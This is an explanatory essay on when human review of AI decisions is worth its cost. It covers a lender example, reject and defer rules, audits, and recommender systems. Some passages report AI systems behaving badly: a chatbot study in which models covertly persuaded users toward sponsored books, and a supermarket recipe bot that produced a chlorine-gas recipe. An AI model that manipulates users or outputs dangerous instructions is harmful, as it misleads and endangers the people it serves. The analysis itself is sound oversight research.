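Reviewing an AI system's outputs is worthwhile if the harm that reviewers prevent exceeds the harm they add plus the cost of their time. To check this, an organisation needs six numbers. In the invented example below, a lender's software recommends which loans to approve, and a wrong recommendation is one to approve a loan that the borrower can't repay.

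| Symbol | Meaning | Lender's figure |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that a recommendation is wrong | 2% |
| *L* | Average loss from a wrong recommendation that nobody corrects | $5,000 |
| *d* | Catch rate | 60% |
| *f* | False-override rate | 3% |
| *K* | Average loss from a false override | $500 |
| *c* | Cost of reviewing one case | $20 |

*L* is an average over all uncorrected errors, including those that do no harm, so it already accounts for the later steps between a wrong output and harm. It covers the borrower's losses as well as the lender's. *K* is smaller because most applicants whom a reviewer wrongly refuses soon borrow elsewhere.

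Reviewing every case pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K* > *c*

By catching errors, reviewers save the lender and its borrowers an average of $60 per application (0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000). False overrides cost $14.70 (0.98 × 0.03 × $500). This leaves a gain of $45.30, which is more than the $20 a review costs.

The reviewers make the lender's decisions wrong more often. Per 1,000 applications, the software alone makes 20 mistakes. With review, 8 of these remain and the reviewers add about 29. Review is still worth its cost because each mistake they add does a tenth as much harm as one they correct. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a simpler rule that assigns the same loss, *L*, to every mistake. Under that rule, review is worth its cost only if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*,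 where *r* is the chance that the decision is still wrong after review. Here that limit is about 96% and the software is right 98% of the time, so the lender would drop a review that is worth $25.30 more than it costs. The simpler rule works well when mistakes in both directions do similar harm.

The calculation also covers high severity and low probability, the cell that PDPC's matrix leaves open. Even a perfect reviewer can't save more than *p* × *L* per case. If an error costs $1 million and occurs once in 100,000 cases, *p* × *L* is $10, so a $20 review costs more than it saves. If the error occurs once in 10,000 cases, *p* × *L* is $100, and a $20 review is worthwhile if the reviewer is reasonably good. Both systems belong in the same cell, so no single level of human involvement is right for every system in it.

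Review becomes less valuable as the software improves. If the lender's other figures stay the same, reviewing everything costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 1.2%. Below 0.5%, it would do more harm than good even if it were free. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result, that a capable enough AI does better alone than with help from people who treat its advice as independent of what they already know when the two overlap. People who combined the information perfectly would always improve the AI's decisions.

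### When review doesn't pay

If the lender's reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the gain from review falls to $5.30, and the lender should stop paying $20 for it. To break even, reviewers would have to catch at least 34.7% of errors, slightly more than the dermatology doctors caught when they checked CORA's answers.

Letting the software run alone may not be the lender's best choice. Without review, its mistakes cost an average of $100 per application, and the lender has other options. For example, loan officers working without the software might cost $45 in mistakes and $45 in time, or $90 per application.

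| Arrangement | Mistakes | Staff time | Total per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | $100.00 | $0 | $100.00 |
| Software, reviewers catch 60% | $54.70 | $20 | $74.70 |
| Software, reviewers catch 20% | $94.70 | $20 | $114.70 |
| Loan officers without software | $45.00 | $45 | $90.00 |

If the reviewers can't improve, the lender should keep its loan officers and not use the software. But it could first try to improve the review, for instance by showing reviewers the applicant's bank statements as well as a score. It could also make the system's mistakes less harmful by capping loan size. A cap that halved the average loss would lower the cost of using the software without review to $50, though the lender would also earn less interest. A company that treats automation as the default will miss that high harm combined with poor review is a reason to change the system or not deploy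 it.

The result also depends on whose losses the lender counts. If only $1,500 of the $5,000 loss falls on the lender and it ignores the rest, good reviewers save it $18 per review by catching errors. It would then drop a $20 review, even though the review is well worth its cost when borrowers' losses are included.

### Which cases to send to a person

The lender can review only some of the recommendations. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. The system should decline whenever its probability of error exceeds the harm of declining divided by the harm of an error. If declining does a fifth as much harm as an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. No other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer refusals to answer.

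In the lender's case, declining means sending the application to a person. Reviewing a case with error probability *p* prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so if false overrides don't matter, review pays when

*p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

If a review costs $20 and catches 60% of errors, and a wrong recommendation loses $5,000, a review saves more than it costs when the chance of error is above 0.67%. Reviewers also sometimes override correct recommendations, which raises this threshold to about 1.2%, the same error rate below which reviewing every recommendation cost more than it saved.

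Suppose that the lender's 1,000 applications fall into two groups.

| Error probability | Applications | Wrong recommendations | Net gain from reviewing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | −$15,940 |
| 8% | 200 | 16 | $41,240 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | $25,300 |

Reviewing only the second group takes a fifth of the work and gains over 60% more. Even reviewers who catch 20% of errors are worth paying for in that group, where they gain $9,240. However, reviewers may catch fewer errors in hard cases than in easy ones.

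All of this depends on the software's confidence scores, which are calibrated if about 1% of the cases given a 1% chance of error are actually wrong. If the first group's true error rate were 3%, the lender would skip 800 reviews that would have gained over $44,000. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues warn in their 2021 survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when a company estimates its confidence scores from data, as it nearly always must. Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* that the rule is then no longer optimal, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of output. A lender might need one for recommended approvals and another for recommended refusals. However, it doesn't need exact probabilities, because it is enough to know which side of the threshold a case is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive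 Classification* (2020) points out.

Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish ambiguous cases, in which the evidence supports more than one answer, from novel ones unlike anything in the training data. A model may give a wrong answer to a novel case with high confidence, so a company may need a separate check that diverts unfamiliar inputs before they reach the model. Language models pose a further problem because they don't come with a reliable probability of error. One substitute is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, but Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) note in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that consistent answers can still be wrong. Their method uses experts' corrections to learn how accurate the model is at each level of agreement.

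An organisation that can't put a price on an error can instead set a maximum error rate for the outputs that no one reviews. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) takes this approach. Experts evaluate some of the outputs, and the organisation uses their verdicts to automate as much as it can without exceeding the limit.

#### Learning to defer

Chow's rule refers cases to a person based only on how uncertain the software's predictions are. Suppose its predictions for two loan applications are equally uncertain. One application is from a market trader, whose takings a loan officer can confirm by phone. The other depends on next year's interest rates, which the officer can't predict any better than the software can. Chow's rule sends both to the officer, but the officer's review is likely to help only with the first.

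Madras and colleagues introduced a method called learning to defer in 2018 to deal with this. The system learns from past cases both how to decide and when a person would decide better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the ideal rule, which is to defer when the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right on the case. That can be true even when the machine is fairly confident, because the person may know something that isn't in its data. The method requires records of the person's past decisions and of the correct answers, which many companies don't have.

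A reviewer's reliability can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. They built a system that uses an expert's recent results to decide whether to send that expert another case, and it outperformed standard versions on three tasks. The experts were simulated, so the gain with real reviewers is uncertain. A company could apply the idea more simply by sending reviewers its hardest cases early in a shift.

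Saketos and colleagues count the delay to later cases among the drawbacks of each review, so their system accepts more of the model's doubtful answers when experts are busy. A company that does this with dangerous decisions is letting its staffing determine how much harm it accepts. It would be safer to make those cases wait for an expert.

If more cases exceed the threshold than reviewers can handle, the company has to rank them. A lender should rank cases by the loss that a minute of review would prevent, because a 2% chance of losing $50,000 is worth more attention than a 10% chance of losing $1,000. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) instead focuses mainly on maximizing the number of correct decisions within a fixed review budget.

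### When supervision is enough

Under human-over-the-loop, some wrong decisions take effect before anyone intervenes. This is acceptable if harm builds up slowly and the supervisor can see it and stop the system while the total is still small. For example, if a faulty pricing system overcharges a shop's customers by a total of $300 an hour and the supervisor stops it after five hours, customers lose $1,500, which the shop can refund.

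In other cases, harm builds up too quickly for supervision to work. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost almost $10 million a minute during a fault, so a supervisor who took five minutes to notice it and stop the trading would have allowed about $49 million in losses. Supervision also fails when a single decision does most of the harm. Halting a diagnostic system after the first unnecessary mastectomy protects later patients, but not the one who had the surgery.

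The harm must also show up in something the supervisor looks at. A supervisor can easily see a jump in refunds, but wrongly refused borrowers mostly go away, and they don't appear on a dashboard of completed loans. *AI and Human Oversight* recommends supervision for systems that process reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. This is partly selective review, because the system hands over any report whose seriousness it can't determine. However, the supervisor won't hear about a serious reaction that the system confidently classifies as minor.

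A company can sometimes give supervisors the time they need. A bank that holds large transfers for a day gives its staff a chance to cancel a wrong one, though the delay annoys customers who are in a hurry. The supervisor must also be willing to stop the system. Chiodo and colleagues list lack of courage among the ways oversight fails, and consider it a particular risk when the supervisor can only let the process continue or halt it. A supervisor who has to justify an hour of lost sales will probably wait for more evidence than one whose employer has agreed in advance when to stop the system.

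### Sampling audits

When a company automates the cases its system rates as easy, the company stops learning whether those cases really are easy. Saketos and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a system that learns from experts' corrections. If the system starts rating one kind of answer too highly, it stops sending those answers to experts and never receives the corrections that would show the mistake.

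A sampling audit, in which someone thoroughly checks a random selection of automated decisions, supplies the missing information. The United States runs sampling audits on a large scale for its Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the procedure. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits.

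Auditing a sample of households does not help the thousands outside it. To prevent errors, states need a second, quicker check before they pay. Audits are therefore a poor substitute for review where individual mistakes are serious, but they are a good way to find out whether a company has automated too much.

Audits can also be slow to reveal a rise in errors. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 applications are easy, the lender audits 5% of those, and the software's error rate on them rises from 0.5% to 3%. After 5,000 applications, the auditors would expect to find six errors instead of one. By then the software would have made about 100 extra mistakes. The lender could audit a larger sample just after a software update, when the error rate is most likely to change, and a smaller one later.

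### Human review of adverse outcomes only

Another compromise is to automate decisions in a person's favour and have an employee approve every decision against them. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives two thresholds for a medical test. The system decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and staff review the scores in between. The thresholds depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how much review costs. An insurer that sends every refusal to an employee has in effect decided that wrong refusals are so harmful that no score justifies an automatic one.

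If the system refuses 10% of applicants and each review costs $20, the insurer pays an average of $2 per application for review. Reviewers see only cases that the system has already refused, so they can't introduce a wrong refusal, though they can still reverse a correct one.

It is hard to decide which outcomes count as adverse. A loan that the borrower can't afford looks like a favourable decision on the day the bank grants it. A household that receives $100 a month too little in food benefits has also been approved, and a company that reviewed only refusals would miss both cases. It should define adverse outcomes by their effect on the person, and include smaller awards and worse terms as well as refusals. It also needs to audit approvals, since people seldom complain about a decision in their favour, even one that later harms them.

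### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) reports that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent that does customer service for a bank, while charges for using the model make up 20 to 25%. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites these figures in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* to argue that banks should require human approval only where it reduces a risk.

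McKinsey's figures support that advice only weakly. They come from the consultancy's own analysis of one kind of task, and McKinsey says model charges are significant for another, writing code. The figures also leave out fixed costs such as infrastructure. Nor does oversight's share of costs show whether each review is expensive. In a hypothetical case where an agent's variable costs are $4 per customer, $3 of which is oversight, and staff review 15% of cases, each review costs $20. (McKinsey expects banks to review 10 to 20% of cases when agents sign up new customers.) Whether $20 is too much depends on the harm the review prevents, which McKinsey doesn't estimate.

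Review time is often easier to measure. Chohlas-Wood reports that experienced caseworkers in one state checked a SNAP case for income errors in under five minutes, while a broader check took about seven and a half minutes. He then simulated guiding such checks with risk scores, which identify households likely to have errors, and with AI flags, which mark the specific entry that looks wrong. With risk scores alone, reviewers must search each case for the errors, and under his main assumptions this costs about seven times as much as using both.

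The size of that advantage depends on the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. No one has yet shown that AI can flag SNAP errors this well, and it can't flag income that an applicant never disclosed. But the advantage persisted across a wide range of other values, plausibly because a reviewer who knows where to look works faster and misses less, which improves both *c* and *d*.

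A company can also use hours as the unit for the whole calculation. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a draft took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer was an AI model, so the experiment isn't evidence about people. The model nearly always checked everything or nothing, even though checking part of a draft would have been worthwhile.

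### Decisions owed to a human judge

Some people object to basing the level of human involvement on the harm of errors. They argue that certain decisions should have a human judge even if the judge makes more mistakes than the machine. *AI and Human Oversight* takes this position on healthcare and criminal justice. It says AI should support professional judgement in these fields, not replace it, because algorithms may not fully capture questions of ethics, accountability and human dignity.

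Suppose that software decides on parole more accurately than a parole board, and that involving the board would only make the software's decisions worse. The rule would then remove the board. A prisoner whom the software refuses might still feel wronged. He had no chance to explain himself to someone who could understand him, and nobody can tell him why they found his case unconvincing or answer for the decision if it was unjust. Neither *L* nor *K* includes any of this. One could add a sum for each decision made without a person, but those who believe he has a right to a hearing would reply that savings elsewhere, however large, shouldn't override that right.

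The disagreement is over whether the way a decision is reached can wrong someone even if the outcome is correct. Most people probably think it can, at least when a state imprisons someone. The claim is much weaker for a tax calculation, where the taxpayer mainly wants the right figure, and nobody has a right to have a human choose their film recommendations.

A right of appeal may meet much of the objection at a lower cost. If one in 20 refused applicants appeals and a full hearing costs $150, hearings cost an average of $7.50 per refusal. Having a person briefly review each refusal costs $20 and doesn't let the applicant speak. Appeals give a full hearing to the applicants who care most about being heard.

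Relying on appeals works for a loan or an insurance policy if the company tells people that they can appeal, gives them reasons they can dispute, and has the case reconsidered afresh by someone with the authority to reverse the decision. It works badly when the harm occurs before the appeal is heard. A prisoner who wins his appeal after six months has still spent six months in prison. Appeals also favour people with the time and confidence to make them, so the company should check who uses them.

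Pan suggests that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. That is reasonable if the reviewer can refuse a recommendation in practice, but if they have no time to read the file, their signature only determines who gets blamed. Chiodo and colleagues find that the more often a person and a system exchange information before a decision, the easier the decision is to explain, but the harder it is to say which of them was responsible.

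### When the worst loss is catastrophic

Average losses can mislead a company if one error could destroy it or kill many people. The lender's software loses $5,000 in 2% of cases, an average of $100 per case. A system that loses $1 billion once in 10 million cases has the same average, so the rule treats the two alike. But the lender sees its losses every week and can cover them with the interest from other loans. The company using the second system has a 90% chance of seeing no loss in its first million cases, and a single loss could bankrupt it.

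The second company also can't know its error rate well enough to use the rule. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million independent trials without a failure. If the true rate were ten times higher, the average loss would be $1,000 per case, and the company probably couldn't tell the difference from its records until the disaster. The company wouldn't bear the whole loss either, because its owners can lose only what they have invested and the victims would bear the rest.

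A human reviewer who catches 60% of errors lowers the chance of disaster only from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 25 million per case, and she may do worse with an error she has never seen. The company should therefore limit the worst possible loss before it considers the average loss. Lonkar proposes a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. The software fails if its error rate on critical items, such as amounts and account numbers, could plausibly exceed a fixed limit, however well it reads everything else. A hospital can likewise set a maximum dose on an insulin pump that neither the software nor a nurse can exceed.

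## Product and content recommendations to consumers

PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, a short summary of the framework, makes the plainest case for leaving the food shop's suggestions unreviewed. It says a wrong product recommendation isn't a serious problem "since the customer can still decide" whether to accept it. Shops, streaming services and social media companies could all defend their recommendation systems this way. The argument assumes that customers decide freely, that a bad decision does them little harm, and that both are true of nearly every customer.

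### Where the argument works

Clothing is the best case for showing shoppers AI recommendations that no employee has checked, because a bad suggestion does them almost no harm. Checking the suggestions first could hardly improve them, since shoppers know their own taste better than an employee does.

Recommending films is nearly as safe. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* points out that people can't get back the time they spend on a film or book they end up disliking. But a viewer can stop watching a film, and loses an evening at most.

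Customers would also lose something if companies held back recommendations until someone had checked them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million Netflix users in the United States. It estimates that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended its most popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, and they make no precise claim about how much users benefit. Still, the 16% fall suggests that people don't depend heavily on the system, since they would find most of their viewing even with random suggestions.

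People also turn down most of what a system recommends. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a six-month experiment with over 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. They randomly divided the 750 films the site ranked highest for each user into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group. For the second group, the researchers only asked users what they expected of the films, which brought them to mind without recommending them. They left the third group alone. Users watched about 3% of the films in the first group.

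### How far recommendations shift choices

However, 3% was more than twice the rate for the other films. Users watched 1.4% of the films that researchers had only asked about and 1.2% of those in the third group. A recommendation therefore does more than remind people that a film exists. Users who had been unsure about a film moved their expectations closer to the site's predicted rating. This helps them if the prediction is right. MovieLens had nothing to sell, but people may put the same trust in a site that is less accurate or less honest.

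*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on what happens when the prediction is wrong. Participants saw a star rating for each of several songs, presented as a system's prediction of how much they would like it, and then said what they would pay. In the first experiment, the ratings were random. In the second, the researchers added errors to a real system's predictions. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price.

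The statistical models in the appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations* imply that each extra star shown on the screen raised the price people would pay by about 18% in the first experiment, 13% in the second and 10% in the third. The rating influenced people even after they had listened, when they should have been able to judge for themselves. Their own taste mattered more. An extra star in the system's unaltered prediction, which it based on participants' earlier ratings, had roughly 2.5 to 6 times the effect of an extra star on the screen.

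This matters even when no one manipulates the ratings, because the researchers' best system was typically wrong by about 0.8 of a star, enough to shift the price by around a tenth. Such errors can also reinforce themselves. Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) describes a cycle in which recommendations shape people's preferences, which then shape the next recommendations. A listener who plays an overrated song therefore gives the system evidence that its rating was right.

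Recommendations from a chatbot can influence people much more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
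|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot did so after a warning, with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot did so while hiding its intent | 40.7% |

The warning and labels did not make a statistically significant difference. Fewer than one in four people reported noticing any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them without labels.

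These participants could have declined every sponsored book, so they were free in PDPC's sense. Persuasion did not clearly leave them worse off, either. When the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept their choice about as often as the others did. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. But the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse than the rest, whereas a company could use the same chatbot to sell a bad pension.

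Shops have reasons to recommend things that aren't best for the customer. *Overcoming Hazards of E-commerce Recommender Systems for Social Good* (Kathriarachchi, Alam and Rashid, 2026) lists, among other hazards, promoting the most profitable products and letting outsiders push a product with fake profiles. A system that promotes the most profitable products is doing what the shop wants, so a shop that judges its recommendations by sales won't notice a problem.

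Trials in simulated supermarkets suggest that recommendations also affect what people eat. In *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*, Grummon, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 1,201 American adults shop three times in a realistic online store. On the second and third visits, one group saw a nutrition grade next to every product, and the store offered healthier alternatives whenever they picked something with a poor grade. The average healthfulness of their selections, on a scale from 1 to 100, rose by 4.7 points more than in a group that saw neither. The starting average across all participants was 57.7.

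Shoppers in this group accepted 27% of the offers, which amounts to well under one of the about 11 items per visit. The grades alone may therefore have caused some of the improvement, but the trial can't separate their effect from that of the offers. Participants didn't pay for the food or receive it, although the researchers had told them that some would. An earlier trial, *Prominent positioning and food swaps are effective interventions*, found that placing healthier products more prominently was enough to reduce the saturated fat in simulated baskets. A system that promoted whatever sold best could presumably make baskets less healthy.

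Under the "customer decides" argument, each customer is in effect the human reviewer of her own recommendations. Customers reject most suggestions, but that protects them only if they reject the bad ones in particular. The song experiments give some reason to doubt that they do, since a false high rating made people value a song more even when they had just heard it. A company that relies on its customers' judgement should check this. A shop, for instance, could compare how often customers bought suggested products that it later found unsuitable with how often they bought suitable ones.

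### Sugary drinks and harm that builds up

IMDA's *Annex C*, an early version of PDPC's food shop example, describes a system that may keep promoting sugary drinks to customers with a particular profile. If public concern about diabetes grows after the launch, the shop may have to adjust the model to promote fewer of these drinks.

Suggesting cola to someone who loves it isn't harmful by the shop's definition, because the customer wants the suggestion. As the system gets better at predicting what such customers will buy, it will suggest more cola. The shop has to change what it counts as a wrong recommendation before any measurement will reveal the problem.

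Repeating a suggestion raises the severity of its harm. A standard can of cola contains about 35 grams of sugar, which does a healthy adult no noticeable harm. If the suggestions lead someone to drink one extra can a week, that adds 1.8 kilograms of sugar a year. If they have this effect on 200,000 customers, some of them will probably become ill as a result. The shop should therefore rate the severity of a year of suggestions to the same customer, as well as the severity of a single suggestion.

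Changing norms can raise the severity of a wrong recommendation even when the system and its customers stay the same. Sugar was just as harmful before people worried about diabetes, but they may not have held a shop responsible for promoting it. A company can't detect this change from its own data, so it needs someone who follows public health advice and has the authority to reopen the assessment.

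IMDA suggests only that the shop promote cola less. A customer might object that she is an adult who likes cola and that the shop has no business protecting her from it. This would be a strong objection if the shop stopped selling cola or hid it from her searches. It is weaker here because the shop has to choose some products to promote, and she has no particular claim to have cola among them.

The problem is how often the same customer gets suggestions for sugary drinks, and the shop can change that for everyone by adjusting the model. It could, for example, limit sugary drinks to one in 20 of the suggestions that any customer sees. Having people approve each suggestion would be the wrong remedy. If the shop makes a million recommendations a day and each check takes ten seconds, it would need about 350 full-time reviewers. They would approve nearly all the cola suggestions, because a reviewer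 who sees one suggestion at a time has no reason to reject it.

The shop also has to check that the adjustment works, because a recommendation system learns from how people respond to it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Users who got this treatment used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than a randomly chosen control group, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

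Luo and colleagues think that many users enjoyed videos of celebrities, and that the system learned this and kept recommending similar ones. Their data fit this explanation, although they randomised only the campaign, not the system's learning. In any case, a company that had counted only how many people saw the reminders would have considered the campaign a success. The food shop should compare what customers with the old and new models have in their baskets, and continue doing so for at least two months.

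### When the average hides the harm

Suppose that a supermarket's app recommends discounted wine to 100,000 customers, and that the offers do harm worth $500 each on average to 1,000 who are recovering from alcohol addiction and no harm to the rest. The average harm across all customers is $5, which hides the much larger harm to those 1,000. The argument that the customer decides fails on both counts for them, because they find it hardest to decline the offers and suffer most if they accept. They may also be more likely than other customers to click on the offers, in which case the system will show them more wine.

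Generated recommendations can fail in ways that recommendations chosen from a company's catalogue wouldn't. In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched Savey Meal-bot, which used a language model to turn leftover ingredients into recipes. The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine* reports that the app produced a recipe for chlorine gas after customers experimented with household products that weren't food. Pekic's *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste* lists "poison bread sandwiches" among the app's other suggestions.

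The Guardian (2023) reported that a notice on the app warned users that no human reviewed the recipes and told them to use their own judgement. This disclaimer relies on the "customer decides" argument. It was probably enough for the people who typed in cleaning products as a joke, but it would have been much less protection for a child or anyone else who didn't know that the mixture was dangerous. The case summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 594* mentions concerns about safety and oversight but no injuries. The supermarket told The Guardian that it would keep fine-tuning its controls.

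One of the most serious documented cases is that of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old girl from London who died in 2017 after viewing harmful content on social media. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the platforms' algorithms had selected and shown her some of this content without her asking for it, and that what she saw had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. A coroner doesn't decide civil or criminal liability, so his conclusion is not a judgment against any company. He sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government and several of the companies.

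Few people would say that a depressed 14-year-old freely chooses how a feed affects her. The harm in her case was far worse than with the sugary drinks, but in both cases the quantity mattered. A moderator might reasonably have let through a single sad post, and some posts about depression help people who feel alone. The coroner was concerned partly with the number of posts she saw, which someone checking posts individually would not have noticed.

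### What people can do without reviewing every recommendation

When a company makes too many recommendations to check each one, its staff can often check the items it recommends instead. The simulated supermarket in Grummon and colleagues' trial stocked 5,550 products. At five minutes each, staff could check the ingredients and suitability of all of them in about 460 hours. If the company made a million recommendations a day, checking each for ten seconds would take about 2,800 hours every day. After the first product check, staff would need to check only new products and those whose recipe or supplier had changed.

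Companies can also exclude whole categories from recommendations while still letting customers search for and buy those products. A supermarket might never recommend alcohol, and a pharmacy might never suggest medicines based on a customer's earlier purchases. The company loses some sales, but it protects vulnerable customers without collecting sensitive information to identify them.

Neither measure is enough for a system like Savey Meal-bot, which writes a new recipe each time. The company can instead restrict what customers enter. If customers had chosen their leftovers from a list of foods, they couldn't have entered cleaning products. Staff would still need to test recipes for combinations of permitted foods, because these can also be unsafe, for example if they give too short a cooking time for chicken.

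Audits by user group can reveal harm that an average hides. If 4% of a shop's suggestions are for sugary drinks, the rate might be 4% for every customer, or 2% for 90% of customers and 22% for the other 10%. The company can define groups by behaviour, such as already buying a lot of sugar, or by a characteristic such as age. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a restaurant chatbot in which names associated with the Black community tended to lower the price range of its recommendations. No single user would have noticed this, because each saw only their own results.

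Complaints reveal different problems than audits do, because a customer may notice something that no one at the company thought to measure. They work best if customers can report a recommendation from the screen where it appears and the report reaches someone who can remove the item from everyone's recommendations. One credible complaint about an unlabelled allergen should be enough to suspend the product from recommendations while staff investigate. For complaints about taste, it would make sense to wait for a pattern before acting.

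User controls, such as a button that hides a topic or turns off personalisation, let customers make some of the decision themselves. But people may not realise how much they would gain from using them. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which an algorithm decided the order in which people saw a list of lotteries. On average, participants were willing to pay to have an algorithm that served them instead of one that produced worse outcomes for them. But their willingness to pay rose by only 15 cents for each additional dollar they stood to gain. A company should therefore make the safest setting the default, especially if its users are young, and let people change it.

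### What EU and UK rules require

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom generally requires a person to approve individual recommendations on online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what they recommend and any options users have to change those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They must assess at least once a year whether their systems contribute to serious risks, including harm to minors and to people's mental well-being, and must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The steps listed in the Act include changing the algorithm.

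The Act is most explicit about human involvement in its rules on complaints. If a platform removes or demotes someone's post, or declines to act on a report of illegal content, the person affected can complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform can't leave it entirely to software. This right doesn't extend to users whose only complaint is that their recommendations are bad for them.

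The UK's Online Safety Act (2023) gives platforms duties to protect children, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, has published codes on how to meet them. Under the children's codes, which have applied since July 2025, services with riskier recommendation systems should keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and make some other harmful content less prominent. Ofcom also expects each service to name a senior person accountable for children's safety. A service may use different measures if they meet the same duties.

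People therefore assess risks and set limits before recommendations are made, and handle complaints afterwards, with little involvement in between. This seems the right approach for feeds that show billions of items a day, provided regulators can check whether the limits work. Both laws mainly cover services that host what other people post or sell, so a shop that recommends only its own stock generally falls outside them. PDPC's food shop would have to set its own limits, subject to ordinary consumer and product safety law.

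### Sorting four recommenders

The four systems below all make recommendations that the user is free to ignore, but they need different levels of human involvement.

| Recommender | Individual recommendations | Where people are involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Human-out-of-the-loop | Regular checks of returns and complaints |
| Groceries | Human-out-of-the-loop | Checks of product data, limits on some categories, audits of baskets by customer group |
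| Health content for teenagers | Human-over-the-loop | Approval of each item before the system may recommend it, live monitoring of repetition |
| Investments | Human-in-the-loop for large or risky investments, human-over-the-loop for the rest | Adviser's approval, limits on products and sums, monitoring of total trades |

For clothes, suppose that 5% of suggestions are wrong, that customers buy one in 50 of the wrong ones, and that each such purchase costs the customer $10 in trouble and postage. The expected harm is one cent per suggestion. A ten-second check by an employee who earns $18 an hour costs five cents, so it would be a waste of money even if the employee caught every mistake. (All the figures in this sorting are invented.)

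Groceries look similar on average. The food shop's million daily recommendations cause an allergic reaction about once every five days. If a reaction does $20,000 of harm, the average harm is 0.4 cents per recommendation. But all of that harm falls on customers with allergies. If they receive 2% of the recommendations, the average harm is 20 cents for each one they see, which would justify a five-cent check that caught more than a quarter of the errors. An automatic filter costs even less and isn't subject to fatigue, but it depends on correct allergen data, so employees should spend their time checking that data. They should also set the limit on sugary drinks, because an allergen filter doesn't address harm that takes years to develop.

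The calculation is much less useful for health content shown to teenagers. Nobody can say with any confidence what one more video about dieting does to a 15-year-old, and the worst outcome is irreversible. The company should limit the risk of that outcome before it considers average effects. A health service with its own app could have a clinician approve every video before the system can recommend it. Checking 30 new videos a day at ten minutes each would take five hours. This approval step is human-in-the-loop, but the system still chooses which approved videos each teenager sees. Someone therefore has to monitor those choices and be able to step in, because 20 sensible videos about weight in one evening may be harmful even if one video isn't.

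A large social network can't have clinicians approve everything its users upload, but it could recommend health content to teenagers only from sources its staff have approved. Recommending no health content would be simpler, but it would deprive teenagers of good information about asthma or contraception that they might be too embarrassed to look for.

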